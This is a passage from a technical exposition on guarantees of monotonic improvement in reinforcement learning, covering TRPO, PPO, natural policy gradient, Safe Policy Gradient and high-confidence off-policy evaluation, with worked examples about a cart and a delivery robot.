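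Metelli and colleagues allow larger steps by replacing worst-case constants with properties of the task. Their penalty depends on how much the two policies differ, averaged over the visited states, and on the spread of the advantages between states. If both quantities are a tenth of their theoretical maximum, the step and the guaranteed gain are each 100 times as large as in conservative policy iteration. Another version uses a separate mixing weight in each state and leaves the policy unchanged wherever the target policy is worse. With this version, the delivery robot could take the shortcut more often without driving any faster at the doorway.

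Metelli and colleagues note that when values are known exactly, ordinary policy iteration approaches the best policy much faster than conservative methods, because it can safely take the full step. Conservative steps are worthwhile when the target policy may be unreliable. However, according to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), neither conservative nor safe policy iteration has a version for function approximators, such as neural networks, that keeps the guarantee at every update.

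### The TRPO bound

A mixture policy is inconvenient for a robot because the learner has to keep adding new policies to the mixture. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO; Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended the bound to any pair of stochastic policies.

Their proof replaces the coin with shared random numbers. Two policies that use the same random numbers can be set up to choose the same action most of the time. The smallest possible chance that they differ in a state is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the differences in their action probabilities. If this distance is at most D in every state, the two policies still agree after t steps with probability at least (1 − D)ᵗ. As before, an error needs two disagreements, so it grows with D². Schulman and colleagues then use the fact that D² is never larger than the KL divergence, and obtain

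J(π′) − J(π) ≥ G(π′) − C · KLmax, with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

Here KLmax is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state, and ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state.

This bound implies monotonic improvement. The right-hand side is zero if the policy stays the same, so its maximum is at least zero. Because the true gain is at least as large as the right-hand side, a learner that picks the maximizing policy never gets worse. The learner does not have to find the maximum, since any policy with a positive right-hand side is an improvement.

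The bound is weak because C is large. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 4 · 0.99/0.0001 = 39,600. A surrogate gain of 0.1 then guarantees an improvement only if the KL divergence stays below 0.1/39,600, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, in every state. Schulman and colleagues used a limit of 0.01 in their experiments, which is nearly 4,000 times as large. For a Gaussian policy with the cart's standard deviation of 0.5 decimetres, a limit of 0.01 lets the mean push shift by about 7 millimetres, while a limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ allows about 0.1 millimetres.

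Even this comparison makes the bound look better than it is, because a smaller update also has a smaller surrogate gain. Suppose an update with a KL divergence of 0.01 has a surrogate gain of 0.1, and the gain falls roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. The guaranteed improvement is then largest at a KL divergence of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, where it is about 0.000006. It would take nearly 16,000 such updates to guarantee a total gain of 0.1.

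C grows quickly as the learner looks further ahead. With ε = 1, it is 360 at γ = 0.9 and about 4 million at γ = 0.999. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, returns can be as high as 100, so advantages, and therefore ε, can be far larger than 1. For the cart, ε is infinite, because a Gaussian push can be arbitrarily large and the penalty for distance is unbounded. The theorem would not apply unless the penalty were capped.

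### What the TRPO algorithm drops from the theorem

Schulman and colleagues say openly that their practical algorithm departs from the theorem, and list most of the differences themselves.

1. The algorithm has no penalty. Because C leads to extremely small steps, TRPO maximises the surrogate gain under a fixed limit on the KL divergence, usually 0.01. A smaller penalty would be another option, but *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that no single value works well across problems, or even throughout one training run.
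2. The limit applies to the average KL divergence over the visited states, not the largest in any state, because a separate constraint for every state is impractical. A large change in a rarely visited state can then pass unnoticed. The delivery robot's doorway is a state of this kind.
3. Estimates from trials replace the exact advantages. The theorem ignores the error in these estimates. Schulman and colleagues write that Kakade and Langford's treatment of it would carry over, but they leave it out for simplicity.
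4. TRPO finds its update by approximating the surrogate with a straight line and the KL divergence with a quadratic curve. It then shortens the step until the surrogate improves and the KL divergence is within its limit. Without this check, some steps were so large that performance collapsed. The check uses the surrogate, though, and for the delivery robot's bold update the surrogate was positive while the return fell.

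*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) later derived a bound that uses the average KL divergence instead of the maximum. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), whose method also limits a separate cost, used this kind of bound to show that a single TRPO step lowers the return by at most εγ√(2 · KL limit)/(1 − γ)², where ε is now the largest average advantage of the new policy in any state. With ε = 1, γ = 0.99 and a KL limit of 0.01, this is about 1,400. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return can never fall by more than 100, so the bound gives no useful guarantee at the usual settings.

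Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, point out that TRPO also departs from the theorem by trying to take the largest step allowed, when the theorem favours very small steps. It does this because it maximises a linear approximation of its objective, which is highest at the edge of the permitted region. They conclude that TRPO's success may owe more to tuning and details of the code than to the guarantee. The theorem explains why limiting the change in a policy is sensible, but it does not show that a KL limit of 0.01 is safe.

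### Exact natural policy gradient

TRPO moves in the direction of the *natural policy gradient*, which is the ordinary gradient rescaled so that step size depends on how much the action probabilities change, not on how far the parameters move. For one kind of policy, following the natural policy gradient improves the return at every update without any penalty or limit.

The policy has to keep a separate preference number for each action in each state and turn these numbers into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its preference. A natural gradient step then adds α · Q(s, a) to each preference, where α is the step size. *Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration* (Nanda and Chen, 2026) uses the update in this form. The update multiplies each action's probability by exp(αA(s, a)) and rescales the results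 to sum to 1.

The performance difference identity then gives a short proof. The update moves probability from actions with lower advantages to actions with higher ones, so the average advantage in a state cannot fall. That average was zero under the old policy, so it is zero or more in every state under the new one. Every term in the identity is therefore zero or more on average, so the return cannot fall, whichever states the new policy visits. This holds for any positive step size.

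At the delivery robot's junction, a step with α = 1 raises the probability of the short cut from 10% to about 23%. The robot still never drives fast at the doorway, so J rises from 1.1 to 1.23. The KL divergence at the junction is about 0.06, six times TRPO's usual limit. With a very large α, the robot would take the short cut almost every time, and J would approach 2. Switching completely caused overshooting in Wagner's example, but it is safe here because each state has its own preferences.

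Nanda and Chen also proved that the method reaches the best policy quickly. They rewrote it as a form of policy iteration that averages past action values and changes the policy gradually. With a constant averaging weight β, the bound on the largest gap between the policy's value and the best possible value shrinks by a factor of 1 − (1 − γ)β per update. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.5, the bound shrinks a hundredfold in about 920 updates. Keeping β at 0.5 means doubling the natural-gradient step size at every update.

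These results are hard to apply to a robot. A robot with continuous sensor readings has too many states to store separate preferences for each, and a neural network shares its parameters between them. An update that helps at the junction can therefore make the policy worse at the doorway, and the proof fails because the average advantage may be negative in some states. The rescaling also takes a lot of computation for large networks. Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, note that it scales poorly, but that without it softmax policies can take exponentially long to learn. A learner without the rescaling could therefore improve at every update but make almost no progress.

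### Proofs about PPO

PPO is a simpler successor to TRPO that has no explicit limit on the KL divergence. Instead, it uses *clipping*, which depends on the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one. If an action in the data had a positive advantage, raising its ratio above a threshold, often 1.2, no longer increases the objective. If the advantage was negative, lowering the ratio below a matching threshold, often 0.8, no longer increases the objective.

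TRPO's theorem does not cover PPO, because clipping removes the incentive to move the policy past a threshold but does not prevent it from moving past. The probabilities of many actions depend on the same parameters, so an update that raises the probability of one action may push another beyond its threshold. Wang and colleagues explain that once a ratio is past the threshold, its gradient is zero, so nothing pulls it back. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states that clipping is "not a hard trust region or a safety guarantee". *Mirror Learning* (2022) likewise concludes that PPO fails to limit the size of its updates, although it often stabilises training in practice.

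*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) changes PPO so that monotonic improvement can be proved. It adds a penalty that pushes the policy back when its KL divergence from the old policy exceeds a limit. The proof uses the largest KL divergence over all states, which has the same practical difficulty as in TRPO.

Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, analysed PPO as gradient ascent that reuses its data, rather than through its connection with TRPO. PPO runs a batch of trials and then makes many small updates from that batch. The first update follows the policy gradient. Later ones still use the states and advantages of the policy that produced the batch, so their direction is increasingly biased. Döring and colleagues proved that this bias is at most a constant times the distance the parameters have moved since the batch.

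They then bounded the smallest gradient that the learner encounters during training. Suppose the learner knows the gradients exactly, collects B batches and makes K updates from each with step size α. If α is below 1/L, the smallest squared gradient is at most

2Δ/(αBK) + α²(K − 1)(2K − 1)c/6

where Δ is the initial gap to the best possible return and c is a constant that depends on the task and the policy. The first term shrinks as training continues. The other term comes from reusing data and shrinks only if the learner reduces the step size or makes fewer updates per batch.

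This proves convergence but not monotonic improvement. At some point the learner reaches a policy around which the return is nearly flat, but the return may fall on the way there, and the flat region may be a plateau of poor policies. Late updates in a batch are the most likely to do harm when the policy is already good, because the true gradient is then small and the bias can exceed it. Döring and colleagues give −x² as a case where the extra updates make the result worse, since a single step of the right size already reaches the top. The cart's curve, −2θ², has the same shape.

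The paper's proof for sampled data is closer to real PPO, though it assumes finite sets of states and actions and slightly modifies the clipping. The paper describes the proof's constants as huge and presents the proof as a way to understand PPO's structure, not as practical guidance. The proof is useful mainly because it supports reusing data when the step size is very small, and an engineer could not use it to certify an update.

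*Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) proves monotonic improvement for a form of PPO in a narrower setting, where PPO is applied to a planner that keeps re-optimising its next actions. If the clipped surrogate does not decrease, neither does the planner's objective. The proof assumes no sampling error, and the objective is a free energy rather than the expected return of a policy.

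### Why a biased value estimate breaks the argument

In practice the learner estimates advantages using a second neural network, the *critic*, which predicts the value of each state. If the critic is systematically wrong, smaller steps no longer guarantee an improvement.

Suppose a loose cable at the doorway catches the delivery robot even when it drives slowly, so the short cut is really worth 0.8, but the critic still predicts 2. The corridor is worth 1. The critic therefore rates the short cut 1 higher than the corridor, although it is actually 0.2 worse. If the robot takes the short cut with probability p, its true return is 1 − 0.2p, so any update that increases p lowers the return, however small the step. Smaller steps lower the return less per update, but if nothing corrects the critic, the robot eventually takes the short cut almost every time.

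For small updates, the surrogate gain grows in proportion to the change in the policy, while the error from visiting different states grows with the square of the change. A small enough step therefore makes that error negligible compared with the gain. The error from a biased critic also grows in proportion to the change, so if it exceeds the gain for a large step, it still exceeds the gain for a small one.

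*Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* notes that errors in approximating the values can cause oscillation and divergence even with unlimited data. The natural gradient proof also fails with such errors, because an update that favours the wrong actions can lower the true average advantage. In Döring and colleagues' result for sampled data, the critic's bias limits how small the bound on the squared gradient can get. If the bias is at most b, trials last T steps, and Π is the largest possible gradient of the logarithm of an action's probability, the bound cannot fall below 12T²Π²b², however long training lasts. For T = 1,000, Π = 1 and b = 0.01, that is 1,200.

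Switching outright to the actions that look best is riskier still. Kakade and Langford cite a standard result that if the estimated values are wrong by up to e, such a switch can lower a state's value by as much as 2γe/(1 − γ), which is 198e when γ = 0.99.

Kakade and Langford's algorithm deals with the problem by testing the proposed policy in fresh trials before adopting any of it. It estimates the policy's average advantage to within a third of a chosen tolerance, and updates only if the estimate is at least two thirds of that tolerance, so the true advantage is at least a third of the tolerance and therefore positive. If the estimate is lower, learning stops. Poor value estimates can thus end learning early, but they cannot lower the return unless the check itself is wrong.

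This protection is easier to arrange in a simulator than on a robot. For each sample, the learner starts from one of the chosen states, follows the old policy for a while, takes one action at random from all those available, and then continues with the old policy. On a robot arm, that random action could be a full-power swing. *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* (2016) suggests running enough trials from the states the policy visits to keep the error small. This too requires returning the machine to the same state repeatedly. Schulman and colleagues describe a variant of TRPO with the same requirement, which they note can usually be met only in simulation. Their other variant uses only complete trials of the current policy, so it can run on a physical machine, but it needs many more trials to estimate the advantages equally well.

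## Proofs that hold when the gradient is estimated from trials

A learner on a real machine has to estimate the gradient and the advantages from a batch of trials, and an unlucky batch can give a gradient that points the wrong way, as one of the cart's did. In *Smoothing policies and safe policy gradients*, Papini and colleagues prove a guarantee that allows for this error. Their algorithm, Safe Policy Gradient (SPG), is essentially REINFORCE with a small fixed step size and a batch that grows until the estimate is accurate enough. Each update then raises the expected return, except with a failure probability that the user sets beforehand.

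Like the proof behind TRPO, this proof subtracts a penalty from a predicted gain. Here the penalty depends on how sharply J can curve as the parameters change, and the learner can compute an upper bound on this curvature before its first trial.

### Bounding the curvature without knowing the task

We could calculate the cart's smoothness constant L because we had a formula for J. We don't have one for a robot, but the learner does have the formula for its own policy. That formula and an upper limit R on the size of any single reward are enough to get a smoothness constant.

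Take a trial with a single action. J is then the average reward over all possible actions, weighted by their probabilities. Changing θ changes only the probabilities, because the reward for a given action in a given state stays the same. Differentiating J twice gives the average of

reward × (score² + h)

where the *score* is the derivative of the logarithm of the action's probability with respect to θ, and h is the second derivative. REINFORCE already uses the score to work out which way θ must move to make an action more likely. Since no reward exceeds R in size, the curvature of J cannot exceed R times the average of score² plus the average size of h. Both averages depend on the policy alone.

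The cart's score is (a − mean push) · s/σ². When the cart starts 2 decimetres from the mark and σ is 0.5, the average of score² is s²/σ² = 16, and h is −16. The end stops cap the penalty at 2.5² = 6.25, so L is at most 6.25 · (16 + 16) = 200. With the cap included, the true curvature is 4 near the best policy and at most about 6 elsewhere. The bound is therefore more than 30 times too large, but calculating it requires no knowledge of the cart's motor or weight.

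Trials with many actions are harder, because an early action affects the later states, and the value of an action therefore changes with θ too. Papini and colleagues deal with this by defining a class of policies that they call *smoothing*. A set of policies is smoothing if there are three numbers that hold in every state and for every setting of the parameters:

- ξ₁, a limit on the average length of the score
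- ξ₂, a limit on the average squared length of the score
- ξ₃, a limit on the average size of h

With several parameters, the score is a vector and h is a matrix, whose size is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The averages are taken over the policy's own actions, so they stay finite even for Gaussian policies. A Gaussian policy's score has no upper limit, because an action can land arbitrarily far from the mean, but such actions are rare enough to keep the averages finite.

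An action's value is at most R/(1 − γ), the return from earning R forever, and it changes with θ at a rate of at most γξ₁R/(1 − γ)². Putting both limits into the second derivative of J and adding up over the discounted steps of a trial gives

L = R/(1 − γ)² · [2γξ₁²/(1 − γ) + ξ₂ + ξ₃]

Suppose the mean of a Gaussian policy is a weighted sum of state features, and the feature vector has length at most M. (The cart has one feature, its offset s.) Then ξ₁ = 2M/(σ√(2π)) and ξ₂ = ξ₃ = M²/σ². Softmax policies, which choose from a list of actions, are also smoothing, with a temperature in place of σ.

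Yuan and colleagues showed in 2021 that the term with ξ₁ is unnecessary. Without it, L is R(ξ₂ + ξ₃)/(1 − γ)², which for a Gaussian policy is 2M²R/(σ²(1 − γ)²). Papini and colleagues use this smaller constant in their simulations.

The reward has to be bounded, but it can be discontinuous. Suppose a gripper earns 1 if it closes on an object and 0 if it misses by a millimetre. A tiny change in θ could turn every success into a failure if the actions were deterministic, but with random actions it only makes success slightly less likely, so J changes gradually.

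### From curvature to a guaranteed gain

Let G be the length of the true gradient. (In the previous section, G was the surrogate gain.) If the learner takes a step of size α along the exact gradient, then

J(new) − J(old) ≥ αG² − α²LG²/2

The first term is what the learner would gain if the slope stayed the same over the whole step. The second is the most that curvature can reduce that gain. The right-hand side is positive for any α between 0 and 2/L and largest at α = 1/L, where it equals G²/(2L). For the cart at θ = 1, with L = 4 and G = 4, the guaranteed gain is 2, which is exactly what the step size of 0.25 achieved. If L were set to the computed bound of 200, the step size would be 0.005, the guaranteed gain 0.04 and the actual gain about 0.08.

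Now replace the true gradient with an estimate ĝ of length Ĝ. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within ε(δ)/√N of the true gradient, where N is the number of trials. The error can then reduce the predicted gain by at most αĜ times that distance, so

J(new) − J(old) ≥ αĜ(Ĝ − ε(δ)/√N) − α²LĜ²/2

If the number of trials N is fixed, the best step size is 1/L multiplied by 1 − ε(δ)/(√N·Ĝ), so the step should be shorter when the estimate is noisier. Once the possible error is as large as the estimate, the best step is zero, and someone has to decide whether to stop learning or run more trials. Papini and colleagues advise against this rule because a batch large enough for late training wastes trials early on, and random swings in Ĝ could end learning too soon.

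They choose the step size and the batch size together instead, so as to get the largest guaranteed gain per trial. Let u be the possible error as a fraction of Ĝ. The guaranteed gain at the best step size is Ĝ²(1 − u)²/(2L), and reaching that accuracy takes ε(δ)²/(u²Ĝ²) trials. The gain per trial is therefore proportional to u²(1 − u)², which is largest at u = ½. This gives

α = 1/(2L) and N = 4ε(δ)²/Ĝ²

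and a guaranteed gain of Ĝ²/(8L). At this batch size, unless the error bound fails, the estimate points within 30 degrees of the true gradient. A step of up to 1/L would still be safe with the same batch, but the guaranteed gain shrinks to zero as the step approaches 1/L.

The guaranteed improvement per trial is Ĝ⁴/(32Lε(δ)²), so it falls to a sixteenth if the gradient halves. Learning therefore needs many more trials as the policy approaches its best.

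### Collecting trials until the batch is large enough

The formula for N depends on Ĝ, which the learner can compute only after running the trials. SPG handles this by running trials one at a time. Before training, the user works out L and the function ε, and the step size stays at 1/(2L). For update k, with failure probability δₖ, the learner does the following.

1. Run one trial with the current policy and add it to the batch.
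2. Recompute the gradient estimate ĝ from the whole batch.
3. If the batch holds i trials, compare i with 4ε(δₖ,ᵢ)²/Ĝ², where δₖ,ᵢ = δₖ/(i(i + 1)). If i is smaller, go back to step 1.
4. Otherwise, set θ ← θ + αĝ, discard the batch and begin update k + 1.

The shrinking δₖ,ᵢ corrects for repeated checking. The learner stops as soon as the estimate is long enough, and each check is another opportunity for it to be that long by chance. If each check had a 5% chance of being wrong, at least one of thousands of checks would almost certainly be wrong. The fractions 1/(i(i + 1)) add up to 1, so the chance that the error bound fails at one or more checks during the update is at most δₖ.

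This correction came late. Papini (2020) presents the same loop without it in the doctoral thesis *Safe Policy Optimization*, and acknowledges in a footnote that a more rigorous analysis would need a different argument and possibly a changing failure probability.

The correction also rules out some ways of calculating ε. An earlier version of the paper by Papini and colleagues used Chebyshev's inequality, under which ε(δ)² grows in proportion to 1/δ. With δₖ,ᵢ in place of δ, the required batch would grow with the square of the number of trials already run, and in practice the loop would never end. The 2022 version uses a bound under which ε(δ)² grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so the expected number of trials is finite unless the true gradient is zero.

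Papini and colleagues (2022) appear to be wrong that the estimate is still correct on average when the learner stops collecting trials. Stopping when the data look favourable generally distorts the average. For example, if we score heads as +1 and tails as −1, stop after one toss if it lands heads, and otherwise toss once more, the average score of a fair coin is +¼ instead of 0. SPG's rule, which stops when the estimate is long, should likewise favour estimates that are too long. The safety proof is still valid because it needs only the error bound, which holds at all the checks at once.

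The user also has to divide the total failure probability δ between updates. If the number of updates K is known in advance, each can have δ/K. If not, update k can have δ/(k(k + 1)). Under either scheme the shares add up to at most δ, so the probability that any update in the run lowers the return is also at most δ. Dividing δ increases the batch size only modestly when the error bound depends on δ through a logarithm. With δ = 0.05 and the error bound used in the example below, spreading δ over 1,000 updates makes each batch about 2.4 times as large. Under Chebyshev's inequality, it would be 1,000 times as large.

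### What one update costs

Papini and colleagues tested SPG in simulation on a one-dimensional control task much like the cart's. The state and the action both lie between −1 and 1, and each action shifts the state by the action's value. The reward penalises the squares of both, so the learner has to bring the state to zero using small actions. A trial has T = 10 steps, γ is 0.9, and the policy is Gaussian with mean θs and σ = 1. The paper gives R = 1 and M = 1.

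The improved constant gives L = 2/(1 − 0.9)² = 200, and the step size is 1/400 = 0.0025. The original formula, with the ξ₁ term, would have given an L of about 1,346.

For the error, the paper uses a refinement of REINFORCE, known as GPOMDP, that credits each reward only to the actions taken before it or at the same step. For a Gaussian policy with d parameters, the error bound is

ε(δ) = (4MR/σ) · W · √(14d · ln(6/δ))

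where W is the sum of the discount factors over a trial, each counted once for every action that gets credit for that step's reward. Here W is about 30.3 and d is 1. With δ = 0.05 the square root is about 8.19, so ε is about 991. If the gradient estimate has length 1, the batch size is 4 · 991², or about 3.9 million trials, and the guaranteed gain is 1/(8 · 200) = 0.000625.

This count is too low for SPG itself, because it assumes the learner checks only once. The table shows the effect of the correction and some other changes. Every row assumes a single check except the two rows about checking.

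| Change to the example | Trials for one update | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 million | 0.0006 |
| Check after every trial | 32 million | 0.0006 |
| Check after every 100 trials | 24 million | 0.0006 |
| Use plain REINFORCE | 18 million | 0.0006 |
| Gradient length 0.5 | 16 million | 0.00016 |
| Noise σ = 0.5 | 16 million | 0.00016 |
| γ = 0.99 and T = 100 | 31 billion | 0.000006 |

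With one-second trials and no reset time, 3.9 million trials would take about 45 days, and 32 million would take more than a year. The last row is probably the closest to a robot, since 100 steps is only two seconds of movement at 50 commands per second. It somewhat overstates the number of trials needed, because longer trials tend to have larger gradients.

Actual progress may be faster than the guarantee, but not much faster, because the step is so short. Even if the slope stayed constant and the estimate were perfect, a step of 0.0025 along a gradient of length 1 would gain only 0.0025, four times the guaranteed amount.

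The required batch may be even larger, because the paper's appendix defines the reward as the sum of the squared state and the squared action, which can reach 2. Unless the experiments rescaled the reward, R should be 2, which would double L and quadruple the batch size.

Loose bounds account for many of the required trials. For a batch size chosen in advance, the Chebyshev bound in the earlier version of the paper gives about 52,000 trials in the same example, 75 times fewer than the newer bound. The newer bound requires fewer trials only when δ must be very small, as when the learner checks repeatedly or makes many updates. Softmax policies have bounded scores, so the learner can use a formula based on how much the estimates actually vary from trial to trial. Papini and colleagues point out that this formula does not work for Gaussian policies, the usual choice for motors, and call for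 tighter bounds for that case.

### Earlier rules for step size and batch size

SPG grew out of two earlier algorithms. In 2013, Matteo Pirotta and colleagues proved the first improvement bound specific to policy gradients and used it to choose the step size at each update. In 2017, Papini, Pirotta and Restelli used the same bound to choose the batch size as well. Both algorithms work only for Gaussian policies whose mean is a weighted sum of fixed features.

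The 2013 bound also has a gain term proportional to α and a penalty proportional to α². The penalty contains the volume of the action space, which is infinite for a Gaussian policy unless the actions are restricted to a bounded range. It also uses the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, whereas SPG uses the gradient's Euclidean length. With 100 parameters, this difference can make the penalty 100 times as large.

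The older bound is competitive on small problems. In the control task above, with one parameter and actions between −1 and 1, its penalty corresponds to an L of about 1,060. The general formula for smoothing policies gives 1,346, and only Yuan and colleagues' constant of 200 is smaller.

A more serious problem, according to Papini and colleagues, is that the 2013 theorem covers only updates along the exact gradient. It defines the new policy as the old parameters plus a step along the true gradient, but a learner can only step along its estimate. The theorem appears to apply to learning from trials because it also contains the estimated gradient. In the cart's unlucky batch, the estimate was +4.5 and the true gradient was −4, so the theorem covers the policy reached by moving along −4 but not the one reached by moving along +4.5.

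The 2017 algorithm relies on the same bound and so has the same gap. SPG's proof closes this gap by applying the curvature bound to the actual update and accounting for the angle between the estimated and true gradients. Papini and colleagues describe theirs as the first rigorous guarantee of monotonic improvement for updates along an estimated gradient. They add that TRPO's bound is more general but impossible to compute exactly for such an update.

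In 2015, Pirotta and colleagues instead assumed that the machine's response and the reward change smoothly with the state and the action. This approach covers policies with no randomness, but the assumption is hard to defend for a robot that touches things, because its response can change abruptly when, for example, a foot meets the ground. SPG needs only bounded rewards, but it relies on random actions for smoothness.

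### Why less exploration noise means smaller steps

For a Gaussian policy, L is proportional to 1/σ², so halving the noise quadruples L and cuts the safe step to a quarter. The cart's computed bound rises from 200 at σ = 0.5 to 5,000 at σ = 0.1. Less noise also makes the gradient harder to estimate, because the scores grow as 1/σ. For a gradient of the same length, the two effects together cut the guaranteed gain per trial by a factor of 16 each time the noise halves.

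This is awkward on hardware, where engineers want to suppress random actions but the guarantee depends on plenty of them. The guarantee also applies only to the policy with its noise. Switching off the randomness after training produces a different policy, which may have a lower return, as in Wagner's example with two decision points that look alike.

SPG keeps σ fixed, but many learners adjust it by gradient ascent along with the other parameters. In *Balancing Learning Speed and Stability in Policy Gradient via Adaptive Exploration*, Papini, Battistello and Restelli (2020) explain that random actions usually lower the reward, so gradient ascent keeps reducing σ. The policy becomes nearly deterministic too early and can get stuck or become unstable.

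The proof also fails if σ changes, because ξ₁, ξ₂ and ξ₃ grow without limit as σ approaches zero. Setting a minimum σ would fix this, but L would then have to be calculated from that minimum at all times. With a minimum of 0.1, a learner would have to take steps a hundred times shorter than necessary while σ was still 1.

Their solution, the SEPG algorithm, alternates between two kinds of update. One changes the mean while σ stays fixed, with a step size proportional to σ². The other changes log σ while the mean stays fixed. For this second update, the three limits are about 0.97, 2 and 2 for any σ, so the learner can calculate a safe step size.

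When SEPG updates σ, it follows the gradient of a modified target: J plus the estimated gain from the next update of the mean. A larger σ allows a longer step, so this target favors continued exploration. Because the direction that improves the target may lower J, the proof includes a bound for steps in any direction. If J falls in the chosen direction, the safe step is zero unless the user tolerates a small drop, in which case the learner may take a short step. With probability at least 1 − δ, no single update lowers the return by more than the tolerated amount, provided the batch is large enough that the gradient error is smaller than the slope in that direction.

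### Neural networks, critics and changing machines

The constants so far apply only to *shallow* policies, in which an engineer chooses the features and learning adjusts only their weights. Most of the robots described earlier used neural networks, which learn their own features. A Gaussian policy with a neural network for its mean is smoothing only if the network's first and second derivatives with respect to its weights stay below fixed limits in every state. Papini and colleagues suggest smooth activation functions such as tanh, but leave the analysis to future work.

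Smooth activations alone would not be enough to bound a network's derivatives. In a two-layer network, the derivative with respect to a first-layer weight grows with the second-layer weights, so it has no fixed bound unless the weights are bounded too. A bound that holds for every allowed weight could make L very large.

SPG also doesn't use a critic, because its proof needs an estimate that approaches the true gradient as the batch grows. With a biased critic, the learner would add trials until ε(δ)/√N was small, then take a step it wrongly treated as safe. Papini and colleagues suggest extending the proof first to a special form of critic that adds no bias to the gradient. Until someone does so, a learner with this guarantee can't use the main tool practical algorithms have for reducing noise in their estimates.

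The constants are set for the worst case at every step, with the largest possible reward and the longest feature vector in every state. Papini and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method too cautious for most problems of interest, and describe their contribution as mostly theoretical. In the earlier version of the paper, they suggested estimating L from data, which would allow longer steps, but the guarantee would no longer hold. They also offer a variant that saves trials by relaxing the guarantee and enforcing only the milestone constraint.

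SPG can avoid getting worse without improving, because it may stall wherever the gradient is close to zero, including on a plateau of poor policies. In the simulated auction, for example, it would go on collecting trials almost indefinitely once its bids had fallen below the threshold. Papini and colleagues do not prove how quickly SPG converges, mainly because its batches keep growing.

The proof also assumes that all the trials in a batch are independent runs of the same policy on the same machine, but machines change with use, as the cooling plants did. A robot that ran 32 million trials for one update would wear out parts and need repairs, so its dynamics would change during the batch. The estimated gradient would average over those changes, and the updated policy would run on a robot whose dynamics had changed again.

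## Statistical tests that compare a new policy with a trusted one

SPG needs so many trials because it has to show that every update is an improvement. Many engineers would accept a baseline guarantee instead, under which no new policy scores lower than a controller they already trust. A statistical test can check this without information about how the learner produced the new policy, so it also works for neural networks and for learners with a biased critic, which SPG's proof does not cover.

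### Testing a policy without running it

Running a new policy to compare its score with the trusted policy's puts the machine at risk if the new policy is bad. *Off-policy evaluation* avoids this by estimating a policy's expected return from trials of a different policy. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) showed how to compute a lower confidence bound on the new policy's expected return from such trials. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by the same authors and also from 2015, built a learning method on this bound. The user chooses a minimum expected return, usually an estimate of the current policy's, and δ, the largest acceptable probability that the method returns a policy below that minimum.

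1. Run a batch of trials with the current policy, and record how likely it was to take each action it took.
2. Set aside a fifth of the trials for choosing a candidate policy and keep the rest for testing it.
3. Search the smaller set for the policy with the best predicted return among those likely to pass the test.
4. Multiply the return of each test trial by a weight that reflects how much more or less likely the candidate would have been to produce that trial. Average the results.
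5. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's expected return. Deploy the candidate if the bound reaches the floor. Otherwise report "No Solution Found" and keep the current policy.

At each step of the trial, the candidate's probability of taking the action is divided by the current policy's probability, and the weight is the product of these ratios. The machine's own randomness cancels out because it is the same for both policies.

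Suppose the delivery robot's trusted policy takes the short cut (reward 2) in 10% of trials and the corridor (reward 1) in the rest, and the candidate would take the short cut half the time. A short-cut trial gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a corridor trial gets 0.5/0.9 = 5/9. If 100 trials contain 10 short cuts, the weighted returns add up to 10 · 5 · 2 + 90 · 5/9 · 1 = 150. The estimate is 150/100 = 1.5, which equals the candidate's expected return, although the robot never ran the candidate.

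The estimate depends heavily on those 10 trials. With 7 short cuts instead of 10, the estimate would be 1.22. A 95% lower bound from 100 trials is typically about 1.03, which is below the current policy's 1.1, so the test would usually reject a much better policy. The typical bound reaches 1.1 at about 140 trials.

The test needs many more trials when a crash is possible. Thomas and colleagues rescale returns so that the worst possible return becomes 0 and the best becomes 1. If the robot could also drive fast into the door frame and score −8, the corridor's score becomes 0.9 and the short cut's becomes 1. The weights of 5/9 and 5 then multiply two nearly equal numbers, and chance variation in the number of short cuts hides the small difference between them. The test now needs about 3,100 trials, even if the robot has never driven fast. But rescaling also treats actions missing from the data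 as if they earned the worst possible score, so a lack of evidence counts against the candidate.

The test trials must be separate from those used in the search because each extra candidate tested on the same data adds a chance of a mistake, as each repeated check does in SPG.

### How cautious the bounds are

Thomas and colleagues compared three ways of computing the lower bound. The first is an inequality that holds without any assumption about the shape of the data's distribution. The second is Student's t-test, which assumes that the average is normally distributed. The third is a bootstrap, which resamples the data 2,000 times to estimate how much the average varies. They call methods that use the t-test or the bootstrap "semi-safe" because the methods' assumptions are reasonable but not exactly true.

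All three were tested on artificial data with a few very large values, which reweighted returns often have. The strict bound was never wrong in 100,000 repetitions at each sample size. The t-test was too cautious with small samples but approached the permitted 5% error rate with larger ones. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% at every sample size.

More cautious tests need more trials to approve a new policy. On a simulated car that has to climb a hill, the strict bound needed 900 trials to produce an improvement, or 400 when the method also limited how far the candidate could move from the initial policy. The bootstrap could approve improvements after as few as 50 trials. When the test was run repeatedly during learning, it accepted a bad policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases on the car, and never on a small grid task or an advertising task built from a company's data. On the grid task,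 conservative policy iteration would have needed more than the 1,400 or so trials plotted to change its policy even once.

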